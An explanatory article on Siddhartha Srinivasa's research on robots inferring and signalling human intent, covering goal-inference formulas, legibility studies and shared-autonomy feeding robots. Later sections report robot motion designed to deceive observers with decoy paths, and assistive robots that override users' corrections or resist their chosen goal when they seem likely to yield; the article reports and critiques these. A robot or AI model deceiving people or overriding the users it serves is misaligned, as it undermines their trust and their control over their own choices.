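# Siddhartha Srinivasa's views on robots inferring and respecting human intent

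## What has Srinivasa said about robots and human intent?

Siddhartha (Sidd) Srinivasa is a roboticist and professor of computer science at the University of Washington. He works on human-robot interaction and robotic manipulation, which covers how robots grasp, push and hand over objects. His robots have worked in kitchens, at dining tables, in warehouses and on city streets. He has said in talks and interviews since at least 2017 that a robot in such places has to take account of what the people around it are trying to do, as well as the objects in front of it.

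### Career

Srinivasa calls himself an "accidental roboticist". He said in *Robotics Expert Sidd Srinivasa on Trends and What's Ripe for Innovation*, a podcast from the Seattle venture capital firm Madrona, that in 1999 he was ready to start a doctorate in mathematics or fluid mechanics. Raj Reddy, then director of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, told him to apply there instead. He finished his PhD at the institute in 2005 and founded the Personal Robotics Lab the same year.

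The lab's best-known machine is HERB, the Home Exploring Robot Butler, a two-armed robot on wheels built for real, cluttered kitchens. Another of its machines is ADA, an assistive arm that can feed a person who cannot eat unaided. In 2017, after 18 years at Carnegie Mellon, Srinivasa moved to the University of Washington. UW CSE had announced the move that January in *Senior faculty hires Sidd Srinivasa and Michael Taylor* (2017). The Seattle technology site GeekWire reported in *Robotics expert moves entire team* that he brought his whole team of more than a dozen researchers with him.

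Since 2014 he has divided his time between universities and companies. He co-founded Berkshire Grey, which automates warehouses, and in 2018 he started Amazon's Robotics AI organisation, where he led about 400 people, according to his University of Washington biography. In November 2022 he joined Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, as a distinguished engineer. Madrona's profile of him, *Sidd Srinivasa*, lists him at Cruise until 2025, the year he became a venture partner at Madrona. When Madrona appointed him, it said he would continue as a professor and head of the Personal Robotics Lab, which lists him as an author on several papers from 2026. As of late 2026, then, he is both an active academic and a part-time investor.

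### Some terms, at one table

A robot and a person might be clearing a table together, with a mug and a plate left on it. The person's intent, or goal, is the outcome she is acting to bring about, such as picking up the mug. The robot cannot observe her intent, but it can observe her hand's trajectory, the path the hand follows over time.

To work out a person's goal from their trajectory, a robot needs an assumption about how people move. Roboticists often write that assumption as a cost function, which gives each trajectory a number, lower being better. Suppose the cost is distance travelled. A straight reach to the mug might be 40 centimetres, while a reach that swings towards the plate before coming back to the mug might be 60. If people mostly choose low-cost trajectories, a hand that sets off towards the plate is probably going for the plate. Working out the probability of each goal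 in this way is called goal inference.

Now suppose the person has limited use of her hands and uses the robot to clear the table. Under teleoperation, she controls the arm directly, for example with a joystick. Under shared autonomy, her commands and the robot's assistance together determine the motion, so she might push the stick roughly towards the mug while the robot lines up the grasp. Goal inference matters much more in the second case, because a robot that helps her towards the plate when she wants the mug works against her.

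### The dance, 2017 and 2018

Srinivasa's clearest early statement comes from the abstract for a seminar he gave at Carnegie Mellon University in the spring of 2017. Payne (2017), in *Sidd Srinivasa*, posted the video on the robotics site Robohub on 7 May that year. Srinivasa observed that robots are fast and dexterous on factory floors but fail under moderate clutter or uncertainty, while human teleoperators do remarkable things with the same machines. The hardware therefore cannot be the whole problem. He concluded that operators have an intuitive model of how objects respond to contact, and that robots lack one.

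Much of the abstract is about that physical gap, and describes robots that push, pull and slide objects as well as grasping them. Srinivasa then wrote that collaborative manipulation is "a dance, demanding the sharing of intentions, inferences, and forces" between robot and human. He did not explain the three terms, but he plausibly had in mind something like two people carrying a sofa through a doorway. Each has a destination, guesses where the other is heading, and feels the other's push through the sofa. Sharing goes both ways, so on this reading a robot that infers its partner's intentions perfectly but reveals nothing of its own is still a poor partner.

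The abstract also says that the lab modelled the human collaborator with Bayesian inference, assigning a probability to each thing the person might be doing and revising it as evidence came in. The lab used trajectory optimisation, a search for a path that scores well on chosen criteria, to produce what he called "fluent collaborative plans".

Srinivasa repeated the passage almost word for word for a lecture at Georgia Tech, *Physics-Based Manipulation With and Around People* (Srinivasa, 2018). The university posted the event notice, *IRIM Robotics Seminar*, in December 2017, and its archive dates the recording to 31 January 2018. Between the two seminars, he gave a keynote in Seattle where, GeekWire reported, he asked for a robot that understands "the cadence of human dialogue, of human needs and wants", referring to the feeding arm.

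### Staying in the kitchen

In *Robotic Butler May Help Humanity*, an undated American Society of Mechanical Engineers interview from after the move, Srinivasa described what he wanted from HERB in practice. Earlier work had concentrated on cleaning up, such as collecting coffee mugs around the lab and loading them into a dishwasher. With the third version, the team wanted a robot that could be close to people and that people would accept and like. When HERB comes into a kitchen, Srinivasa said, "a human may not want to leave the kitchen" if the two can work together.

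He described two lines of study. One was shared workspace collaboration, such as a person and HERB putting together a bookshelf. The other was long-range prediction of people, so that the robot could pass safely through a hallway or a crowd. At the bookshelf, the robot needs to predict which part the person will reach for in the next second or so, while in the hallway it needs to predict where someone several metres away is going to be.

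ASME also quotes him as saying that HERB should be "expressive in its attentions". "Attentions" may be a transcription error for "intentions", which would make more sense and fit the lab's research on legibility, the property of motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Since this is a guess, the phrase is weak evidence of his views.

### Entering people's worlds, 2022

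By 2022 Srinivasa was running robotics AI at Amazon. In Amazon Science's *Robotics at Amazon*, a conversation with two colleagues, he said that "our robots are entering people's worlds" and so must respect the complicated interactions there. People who are walking or driving also take part in a "complex social dance" beyond the task itself, and a robot must first be aware of that dance and then join it. Here the dance is among strangers who happen to share a space, whereas in 2017 the word described two partners handling the same object.

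Srinivasa said that it is sometimes hard to tell what other drivers are thinking, and that "closing the loop", or deciding how to act on that inference, "is even harder".

Tye Brady, chief technologist for Amazon's robotics, sounded more relaxed in the same conversation. When engineers design machines right, Brady said, "humans never complicate the problem". A robot in trouble can ask an employee for help and learn from the answer. The two men disagreed partly because they had different settings in mind. Brady was talking about warehouses, where Amazon sets the rules and the people nearby are its own staff. Srinivasa's example was driving, where nobody can stop to ask the driver in the next lane what they are about to do. His stronger claims about inference apply best to settings like driving.

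### Chess and the corridor

Srinivasa compared driving with chess to explain why prediction is so hard. Chess opponents are easier to predict, he said, because the rules are "well laid out". He added that a player who assumes an optimal opponent will do well even against a weaker one, and "that's a guarantee in certain two-player games". He said people and robots in a shared space are playing a "cooperative game of making sure everybody wins", where even the other players' good intentions are very hard to predict.

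The second point is more interesting because it makes prediction unnecessary, while the first only makes it easier. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent's best reply is also the one that harms the player most. A player who prepares for that reply has prepared for the worst case, and any mistake by the opponent leaves the player with the same result or a better one. Formally, if u(a, b) is the player's payoff from strategy a against strategy b, the player picks the a whose minimum payoff over all b is highest. No opponent can push the payoff below that minimum, so the player is safe without predicting the opponent's moves, though predicting them might still win the game faster.

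Srinivasa gave no worked example of the cooperative case, but two people meeting head-on in a corridor illustrate it. Each steps to their own right or left. If both choose right or both choose left, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise, they block each other and each scores 0.

| | Person steps right | Person steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Robot steps right | 1 | 0 |
| Robot steps left | 0 | 1 |

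Even a robot that is certain the person is perfectly rational does not know which way to step, because the plan where both step right and the plan where both step left are both optimal. Two perfectly rational agents can therefore choose different plans and walk into each other.

What can the robot guarantee by itself? Say it steps right with probability x and the person steps right with probability q. The robot's expected score is

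xq + (1 − x)(1 − q).

If x is 1/2, this equals 1/2 whatever q is, so tossing a coin guarantees 1/2. No other choice guarantees more, because a robot that favours the right scores only 1 − x against someone who always steps left, and a robot that favours the left scores only x against someone who always steps right.

If the robot instead predicts the person's side and matches it, its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, where p is the probability that the prediction is correct. With p at 0.9, the robot passes cleanly nine times in ten, compared with five in ten for the coin. If p is below 1/2, it does worse than the coin. To score above 1/2, the robot has to know something about the other person. In this sense, a cooperative robot needs inference that a chess program can do without.

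Some of that knowledge is easy to get. Where everyone keeps to the right, p is close to 1 before anyone has moved. Philipp Michel, who worked on Amazon's sidewalk delivery robot Scout, said in the Amazon Science conversation that Scout should behave like normal traffic because people are used to that, but that people do not necessarily expect a new device to behave like a pedestrian. People may therefore have trouble predicting the robot even when it predicts them well.

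The calculation above also assumes the person's step is fixed, but people react to the robot. Suppose the robot and the person start towards incompatible sides, and each notices and switches. They block each other again, even though each read the other's last move perfectly. If each switches independently with probability s, the chance that exactly one of them switches is 2s(1 − s), which is never more than 1/2. They get past each other reliably only if one gives way and the other can see it. This is probably close to what Srinivasa meant by closing the loop.

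In real traffic, people's interests align less than they do in the corridor. Two drivers at a merge both want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first. The zero-sum guarantee fails there too. A robot could assume the worst of everybody, but its safest plan would then often be to stand still, which would keep it from tasks such as clearing tables.

### Priorities since 2025

Srinivasa says much less about human intent when he discusses robotics as a business. On the Madrona podcast, recorded before he joined the firm, he called safety "a must-have" and said that designers have to assume robots will fail. A robot that misses its grasp may not even detect the miss. He also wanted systems to use human feedback "whenever and wherever possible", by which he meant people annotating data and supervising robots so that the machines learn from experience. Taking instruction from people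 in this way is a different problem from predicting what a passer-by is about to do.

In a 2025 interview with GeekWire, on joining Madrona, Srinivasa said the missing breakthrough was generalization, the ability to cope with situations a robot has not met before. He described staining a fence and becoming an expert by the time he had done a fifth of it. He said robots need to adapt like that, efficiently and safely, and that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal) needs too much data for that. He put general-purpose robots at least five years behind self-driving cars, which he considered close to solved.

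He told founders that there has to be "a pull for robotics, not a push", with demand coming from a real customer need. On jobs, he rejected as lazy the argument that the Industrial Revolution created more work than it destroyed, because the people who lost the old jobs were not the ones who got the new ones. Pittsburgh's steelworkers, for example, did not become technology workers. He called retraining "a societal imperative". Although he built HERB, he also listed clearing the table among the tasks that robots can now manage but few people want to pay for.

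Almost none of the GeekWire interview is about intent. The closest part is the advice about customer need, but a founder learns what customers need by asking them before building anything. Srinivasa has done this himself. In Amazon Science's *Amazon Robotics AI leaders believe now is a 'particularly good time'*, he traced the feeding project to a visit to a Chicago rehabilitation hospital, where he asked people what would make their lives better. The GeekWire interview isn't evidence that he has changed his mind, because the questions were about investment, start-ups and Seattle, and the Personal Robotics Lab still describes its purpose as robots that do complex physical tasks "with and around people".

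Srinivasa's most recent long interview is with Brad Porter, who recruited him to Amazon, on Cobot's podcast *Deployed*. The episode list in Pod Engine's *Running AI Agents at Amazon Scale* (2026) dates it to 30 June 2026. Much of the podcast's summary covers his case against humanoid robots as the default design, but it also describes the feeding robot as "really a problem about dignity". That phrase is safer to treat as the host's interpretation than as a quotation from Srinivasa.

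## How can a robot read a person's goal and show its own?

In his talks, Srinivasa calls for robots that share intentions with people, but he does not explain how they would do this. The details are in papers he wrote at Carnegie Mellon with Anca Dragan, then his doctoral student. They used the same model for both reading a person's goal and showing the robot's own. The robot infers a person's goal from the path of her hand. It also assumes that she infers its goal in the same way from the path of its arm, so it chooses a path that leads her to the correct goal.

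In 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa derived the central formula so that a robot could infer the goal of a person teleoperating it and help them reach it. A year later, they reversed the formula so that a robot could show its own goal.

### From a path to a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the derivation. Suppose a hand started at S, has reached Q, and could be heading for any of several goals G. Bayes' rule gives

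P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) P(G).

P(G) is the prior, the probability of each goal before the hand moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The harder term is P(path so far | G), the probability that someone who wants G would make the movement seen so far. It equals the total probability of the complete paths from S to G that begin with that movement, divided by the total probability of all paths from S to G.

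That calls for a probability for every path. Psychologists have found that people, including infants, expect others to act efficiently towards their goals, which in the model means choosing paths with a low cost C. But nobody is astonished by a slightly crooked reach. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let costlier paths happen, and made them exponentially less likely:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path)).

Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

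Adding up every possible path is too slow for a robot arm with many joints. The last step is an approximation, Laplace's method, which replaces each sum by a constant times the value for its single best path. If V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, the sum over all paths from Q to G becomes a constant times exp(−V_G(Q)). When C is quadratic the constants cancel, and the result is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

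The top line contains the cost of reaching G by way of the movement seen so far, and the bottom line contains the cost of the best route from the start. A goal becomes less probable as the gap between these costs widens, which happens when the movement is a worse way of getting there.

If C does not depend on the goal, C(path so far) is the same for every goal and cancels when the observer divides by the total. The observer then draws the same conclusion about the goal whether the hand wandered before reaching Q or went straight there.

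### Two scores that can conflict

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictability (moving in the expected way) and legibility (making intentions clear) are different properties and often contradict each other. Roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion would automatically be legible.

Predictability, the property of motion that matches what an observer expects once the goal is known, runs from goal to motion. Its score is

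predictability = exp(−C(path)),

so the cheapest path is always the most predictable. Legibility runs the other way, from motion to goal. Its score is

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where G\* is the robot's actual goal and f(t) is a weight that shrinks over time, such as T − t for a movement lasting T seconds. This is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with early moments counting most.

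The two scores diverge when goals are close together. If the mug stands next to the plate, the most efficient reach for the mug is, for most of its length, also a nearly perfect reach for the plate. The motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, but an observer who doesn't know it learns almost nothing until the end. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting, since people write a diary in their usual scrawl but take more care over a note that someone else has to read.

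An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let cost be path length, and let a robot hand start at (0, 0) with possible goals at (−1, 4) and (1, 4), equally likely at first. The robot is aiming for the one on the right. (Path length is not quadratic, so the formula is only an approximation here.)

The straight path passes through (0.5, 2), which is 2.06 from the right goal and 2.50 from the left. Both goals are the same distance from the start, so only these two numbers matter:

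P(right) = exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)) ≈ 0.61.

If the hand swings out through (2, 2), it is slightly further from the right goal, at 2.24, but much further from the left one, at 3.61, so P(right) rises to about 0.80.

| Route to the right goal | P(right) at the midway point | Total length | Predictability, relative to the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through (0.5, 2) | 61% | 4.12 | 1 |
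| Through (2, 2) | 80% | 5.06 | 0.39 |

By taking a path 23% longer, the robot adds 19 percentage points to the probability that an observer assigns to its actual goal. The probabilities would be the same if a person were moving their hand and a robot were observing.

Animators have long exaggerated movements for this reason. Dragan and Srinivasa started from the straight path and had the computer adjust it repeatedly to raise the legibility score. The path bent away from the other goal, even though they had not programmed exaggeration into the robot.

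### Did people see the difference?

To test the theory, Dragan and colleagues recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a dot on a screen, the robot HERB or a human actor reached towards one of two objects placed close together. Each of the three had a predictable and a legible version of the movement.

Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, compared with 2.5 expected from random guessing. The difference was statistically significant (p = .019) but small, with the type of motion accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

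The other participants knew the goal. They drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated how well the motion matched their drawing. Overall they rated the predictable motion 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, again a small effect. The result was clear for the dot. For the human actor, the paper counts the result as support but reports a p-value of 0.28, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The figure, which Dragan's thesis repeats, may be a misprint for 0.028, but as printed it does not support the claim.

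The prediction failed for HERB, and people found the exaggerated reach at least as expected as the straight one. The researchers then asked five local people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that HERB would have to reach from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

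This is a more serious problem than the small effects, because both scores and the goal formula depend on C. If five people have five different cost functions in mind, a robot using one of them will misjudge what most of the other people infer. The robot could learn C from each person's demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning, or people could get used to the robot.

In her 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan tested whether familiarity helps. She first showed 16 people HERB making a predictable reach in a different scene, and 70% of them then picked the predictable version as closer to what they expected. The thesis reports p = .0251, which is hard to reconcile with 16 people making one choice each, since 11 or more of 16 would pick the predictable version by chance about one time in ten. I would treat this only as a hint that familiarity helps.

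### How much exaggeration is too much?

If the hand in the example above swings out further, through (10, 2), P(right) rises to 88%, but the path is 4.7 times as long as the straight one. At that height, moving the hand further out always raises the probability a little. Dragan and Srinivasa proved something similar for their cost function, which adds up squared speed over the movement. With two goals, their optimiser could keep making the path more unpredictable, and the legibility score would keep rising.

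The fault is that the list of goals contains only the mug and the plate. Their probabilities have to add up to 1, so a movement that makes no sense for either still counts as evidence for whichever it fits less badly. The wandering that dropped out of the formula would make a real person start to think that the robot had broken down or had some other goal.

The remedy in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) is a "trust region", in which the robot maximises legibility only among paths with C(path) ≤ β, where β is a cap on cost. In the example, a cap of 5.5 would allow the swing through (2, 2) and rule out the one through (10, 2). Dragan acknowledges in her thesis that this is a patch, that a fuller model would include "something else" among the goals, and that both approaches require someone to tune a number.

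To find a good cap, the pair recruited 320 people online and got usable data from 297. Each person watched a slow, 28-second video of a dot heading for one of two goals and stopped it when confident of the goal. The researchers compared the predictable path with six legible ones, whose caps (β) doubled from 10 to 320. The cap accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than the type of motion had in the earlier experiment. Every path with β of 20 or more scored higher than the predictable one, and the path with β of 40 had the best average.

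They had also expected scores to fall at high values of β, but they did not fall significantly. At β = 320, people tended either to guess almost at once or to wait until the dot arrived, so the measure missed any confusion in between. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path before answering. Confidence and accuracy were higher at 40 than at 0 or 320, and people at 320 were much more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal (p < .001).

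The printed p-value for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 is 0.45, which cannot be right because the reported test statistic, t(57) = 2.43, would normally give about 0.02. The main evidence for a trust region is therefore the "neither goal" answers, which are strong evidence that people stop reasoning as the model assumes. The best value of 40 is specific to one scene and one cost function, so another robot would need its own.

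### Working beside the robot

Dragan's thesis describes a study she ran with Srinivasa and two other colleagues, in which 18 people worked with HERB in person to fill tea orders. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, participants identified the right one in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion.

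Total task time did not differ significantly, partly because some people guessed early and then looked back to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, contrary to the theory. Dragan explains this by proposing that people who grasp the goal easily decide afterwards that the movement was the natural one. If so, the conflict between legibility and predictability matters less to someone working with a robot than you would expect from the equations.

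### The same model can deceive

The formula does not require the robot to be honest, so the robot could also use it to calculate which path will make a person believe something false. In the worked example, a hand reaching for the right goal could go through (−2, 2) instead. The observer would then give the right goal only a 20% chance, and the path would be 56% longer than the straight one.

Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Srinivasa studied deliberately deceptive robot motion. Dragan's thesis describes three strategies: heading for a decoy, switching between goals, and keeping both goals equally likely for as long as possible. With two goals, the decoy strategy minimises legibility. The model predicted that this strategy would deceive best, and online tests with 313 people supported the prediction. Another online test with 120 people found that HERB's arm could also deceive observers.

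Twelve people then played a game where they had to guess which bottle HERB was reaching for and grab it first. After two straightforward rounds, the robot misled them. Their trust in it fell, and they rated it a better opponent. Only seven thought the deception was intentional, while others attributed it to the way the arm had to move. The sample is too small to estimate how much trust people would lose in other settings, but these mixed reactions suggest that a robot could mislead people without their realising it.

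Dragan suggests uses for deception in sport, games and physical therapy, where a robot might trick patients into pushing harder. She also points out that a robot able to measure deception can avoid it. This matters in practice because some people in the tea study felt tricked by an ordinary planner that merely avoided collisions.

### What has changed since 2025?

Researchers still use the 2013 definitions and the legibility score. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) uses the score in work on generating motion that is more or less expressive on demand. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also keeps the 2013 distinction and adds that a robot can make its goal obvious and still startle people with jitter or sudden replanning.

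The most direct challenge concerns what counts as a goal. A pedestrian in a corridor can usually see where a robot is going but needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. They kept the Bayesian cost model but changed the list of goals.

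One version of the robot signalled which end of the hallway it was heading for. Another applied the goal formula to the walker's path to estimate which side the walker preferred, then signalled that it would take the other side, so a single controller used the model both to infer the walker's intent and to show the robot's own. On a nine-point scale for competence, people rated the version that signalled its destination 4.62 and the one that adapted its side 5.66. A robot with no legibility term scored 5.05, which was not significantly different from the destination version's score. Walkers also changed speed more abruptly around the robot that signalled its destination.

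These results don't refute the inference formula, but they show that it is of little use when the robot conveys information nobody is looking for. They are also relevant to the corridor problem from Srinivasa's remarks about driving and chess, because the best-rated versions differed from the rest by adapting to the other person.

Goyal and colleagues also account for distraction by dividing the cost by a number λ that grows as the pedestrian pays less attention. In the worked example, setting λ to 2 lowers the observer's confidence from 80% to 66%. In a second study, again with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

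Walker's 2025 University of Washington dissertation, *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, moves further from the original approach. Srinivasa was on the reading committee, and Maya Cakmak was the chair. Dragan and colleagues had concluded that robots "must change the way they plan their motion", but Walker proposes leaving a behaviour's specification unchanged and adding a separate layer that makes the behaviour understandable when the robot carries it out. That layer can use legible motion, screens, projected images, sound or speech, though Walker warns that altering motion can make the robot worse at its task.

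Walker also gives cases that a short list of goals handles badly. In one, an operator sees a robot prodding an object in a crowded bin and cannot tell whether it is failing to grasp the object or pushing it aside to reach another. In another, a robot sent to check one box inspects several others first, because its program rewards it for finding new information. Its behaviour is consistent, but an observer who expects efficiency may think it is broken. The observer has assumed the wrong cost function, and a clearer reach would not explain why the robot is pursuing something else. Walker narrows the role of legible motion but does not dispute the mathematics. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether motion or another channel works best for conveying the same navigation intent.

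In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that infers which object a user is steering towards, then moves in a way that reveals what it has inferred. They tested it in a simulation with 20 people and two objects in almost the same direction. With ordinary assistance, users correctly named the robot's inferred goal halfway through in 54% of trials, barely better than chance. With legible assistance, they did so in 96% to 99%.

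In a test with 15 people on a real arm, users put 27% less effort into the controls with legible assistance, but the task was 12% slower. Some people in the simulation found the strongest setting too assertive and preferred a milder one, which fits the earlier finding that more exaggeration is not always better. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Its motion would then make the mistake easier to see, but the robot would also have most of the control.

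## Who stays in control when a robot helps?

In *Robots' final frontier?*, Thompson describes the 2014 visit to a Chicago rehabilitation hospital that led to Srinivasa's feeding project. When Srinivasa asked a paralysed 11-year-old girl there what type of robot he could make for her, she replied, "I want to be able to feed myself."

A robot could feed a person and still leave them without control if it also decided what they ate and when. In 2019, Srinivasa's lab had a robotic arm that could spear food and hold it to a person's mouth. He told the University of Washington's news service that year that the goal was "to give people a bit more control over their lives", and that the lab wanted to empower caregivers, not replace them. A caregiver could set up the plate and then do something else while the person ate.

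Both statements concern user agency, a person's power to decide what happens, when and how, including when a robot does the physical work. Exercising that power with an assistive arm is tiring because a typical joystick controls two directions of movement at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes to move the arm forward, raise it or turn the wrist. Thompson writes that one owner told Srinivasa it took him 45 minutes to eat three bites. Automation speeds this up, but it can also take decisions away from the user.

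### Two ways to share control

In policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in 2013, the robot predicts one goal and mixes the user's command with its own action towards that goal. In its simplest form,

motion = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's action,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence. When confidence is low, the user steers alone. This limits the damage from a wrong guess, but the user may get no help with the hardest part of the job. Mixing can also go wrong when both halves are sensible. If she steers left around a vase and the robot steers right around it, the average hits the vase.

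Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, dropped the single prediction. Their robot gives each goal g a probability b(g), using the goal-inference formula from the previous section. For every action a, it then calculates

Q(a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(a),

where Q_g(a) is the cost of taking that action now plus the lowest cost of finishing the task afterwards, if the goal is g. The robot takes the action with the lowest Q, which is the lowest expected remaining cost over all the goals the user may have.

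Suppose there are two cups on a table. The figures below are invented, and show how much remaining cost each movement saves.

| Movement | User wants the left cup | User wants the right cup |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1.2 | −0.5 |

If p is the probability that she wants the left cup, moving left saves 1.2p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.5 on average. That is more than 1 only when p is above 1.5/1.7, or about 88%. Below that, the robot should go forward. A robot that acted on the likelier goal would move left at 51%, for an expected saving of 0.37.

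Javdani and colleagues had to change the inference as well. The earlier formula uses the path of the hand as evidence, but here the robot's help is part of that path. A robot that rated the left cup as more likely would move left, count its own movement as evidence and rate the left cup higher still. To prevent this, they had the robot infer the goal only from the user's joystick commands.

### What hindsight optimization leaves out

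The robot's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. An exact solution would find the single plan with the lowest average cost over the possible goals, taking into account that the robot may stay unsure of the goal for some time, but this is generally too hard to compute for continuous motion. Hindsight optimization instead finds the best plan for each goal separately and averages their costs, as if the robot were going to learn the goal right after its next move. This average is never higher than the exact solution's cost, because knowing the goal cannot make the best plan worse.

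The shortcut leaves out the value of learning the user's goal. Suppose the way forward is blocked, moving right mirrors moving left, and each cup is equally likely to be the goal. The robot can ask which cup the user wants, with a penalty of 0.3, and has no other way to find out. Guessing twice saves 0.35 each time, or 0.7 in total. Asking and then moving towards the correct cup saves −0.3 + 1.2 = 0.9, so the robot should ask. But hindsight optimization assumes that the robot will know the goal by the second move anyway, so it values guessing at 0.35 + 1.2 = 1.55, and the robot guesses.

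Javdani and colleagues accept this partly because the user is normally steering all the time, so the robot keeps receiving information. Another reason is the user's agency. A robot that moved to gather information would take the arm to wherever the user's commands for different goals would differ most, which might not be anywhere she wanted to go. They expected people to find that frustrating.

### Was the fastest method the one people preferred?

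In the 2015 study, ten people with robotics experience used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with policy blending and once with hindsight optimization. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = .006) and moved the joysticks less (p = .021).

They nevertheless leaned towards blending. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), the average preference was 2.9, but with so few people the difference from the neutral score of 4 was not statistically significant. One participant got faster with hindsight optimization but disliked feeling that it had "a mind of its own". The joystick records show that some people who liked hindsight optimization let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the help.

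Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, again including Srinivasa, tried a harder task in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017). They recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed results from 22. Participants had to line up a fork above one of three bites of food, five times with each of four methods.

| Method | What the robot did while lining up the fork | Speed | Users' ranking |
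|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Followed the joystick | No significant difference from blending | Above blending and full autonomy on average, but not significantly |
| Policy blending | Helped once it was confident of the bite | No significant difference from direct teleoperation | Lowest on average |
| Hindsight optimization | Helped throughout | Faster than direct teleoperation and blending | Significantly above blending |
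| Full autonomy | Chose the bite and did all the moving | Fastest | Below direct teleoperation on average, but not significantly |

The fastest method was not the favourite in either study. One person called full autonomy the fastest and easiest, but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Because the robot took over both the choice of bite and the steering, we can't tell from the study how much people disliked losing each.

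People clearly preferred hindsight optimization to blending here, so they did not dislike extra help in itself. The hard part, turning the fork to point down, came before the robot could tell which bite the person wanted. With blending, people waited an average of 29.4 seconds for any help. They finished in an average of 18.5 seconds with hindsight optimization, and eight of the 22 never had to switch joystick modes.

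Hindsight optimization also had the highest success rate, significantly above direct teleoperation and blending, and slightly but not significantly above full autonomy. Javdani and colleagues attributed its advantage over full autonomy to people correcting small errors in the robot's estimate of where the food was. But even when the robot had inferred the right goal, it could override these corrections and keep moving the fork back to the wrong spot.

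The same paper describes a test where the person and the robot had separate jobs. HERB stamped four gift boxes while each of the 28 participants tied ribbons round them in any order. With hindsight optimization, HERB kept updating its estimate of which box the person was going for and never came within 8 centimetres of their hand. When it predicted once and committed to that prediction, it was that close 0.44% of the time. Hindsight optimization was slower, at 65.9 seconds against 60.6. People's ratings depended on whether they had seen a collision, and the method made no significant difference beyond that.

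### Should a robot change the user's mind?

Hindsight optimization treats the user's goal as fixed and leaves all the adapting to the robot. Stefanos Nikolaidis, another of Srinivasa's doctoral students, questioned this approach. In the abstract for a talk at the University of Maryland, he called for robots that "actively guide people towards better ways of doing their task". He described the partnership as a "dance of inference and action", which recalls Srinivasa's favourite comparison but gives the robot more of the lead.

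Srinivasa's models represent a person's adaptability as the probability that they will switch to a strategy the robot has just demonstrated. The robot estimates this probability as the two work together. It keeps to its own strategy if the person seems adaptable, expecting them to switch, but follows theirs if they are stubborn. Nikolaidis, Srinivasa and colleagues first applied this to a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room, then extended it to teleoperation in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), where the example is a user clearing a table who steers the robot towards the left bottle.

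Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot scores the right bottle at 10 and the left at 6, and subtracts 1 for the time lost in a disagreement. If the user gives way with probability α, disagreeing scores 10α + 6(1 − α) − 1 on average, while going along with the user scores 6. Disagreeing scores higher whenever α is above 0.25, so the robot should then resist any user with more than a one in four chance of giving in.

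There is a reasonable case for this. The robot may know that it has a poor angle on the left bottle and will probably drop it, when the user cannot tell. If all she wants is a clear table, she benefits if the robot persuades her to change her plan. Nikolaidis reports that teams in experiments with people performed significantly better when the human and robot adapted to each other than when only the robot adapted.

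The objection from user agency is that the 10 and the 6 are the robot's ratings. If she wants the left bottle because she is thirsty, the ratings are wrong, and the robot counts her giving in as a success. Adaptability also measures how readily someone yields, not whether they agree. A person who finds a joystick exhausting may yield sooner than someone with strong hands, so the robot would steer her more even though she depends on it more.

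*Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019), from a different group, argues that a robot may suggest a better path but should comply if the person insists, because otherwise they may lose trust and stop using it. This rule is sensible for disagreements about means, such as which way round to carry a table. It is less reassuring when a robot is feeding someone, because the choice of bite is the goal itself and nobody should have to insist on it. If a robot knowingly steers a person away from what she wants, it has inferred her intent but not respected it, unless the change serves something she wants more.

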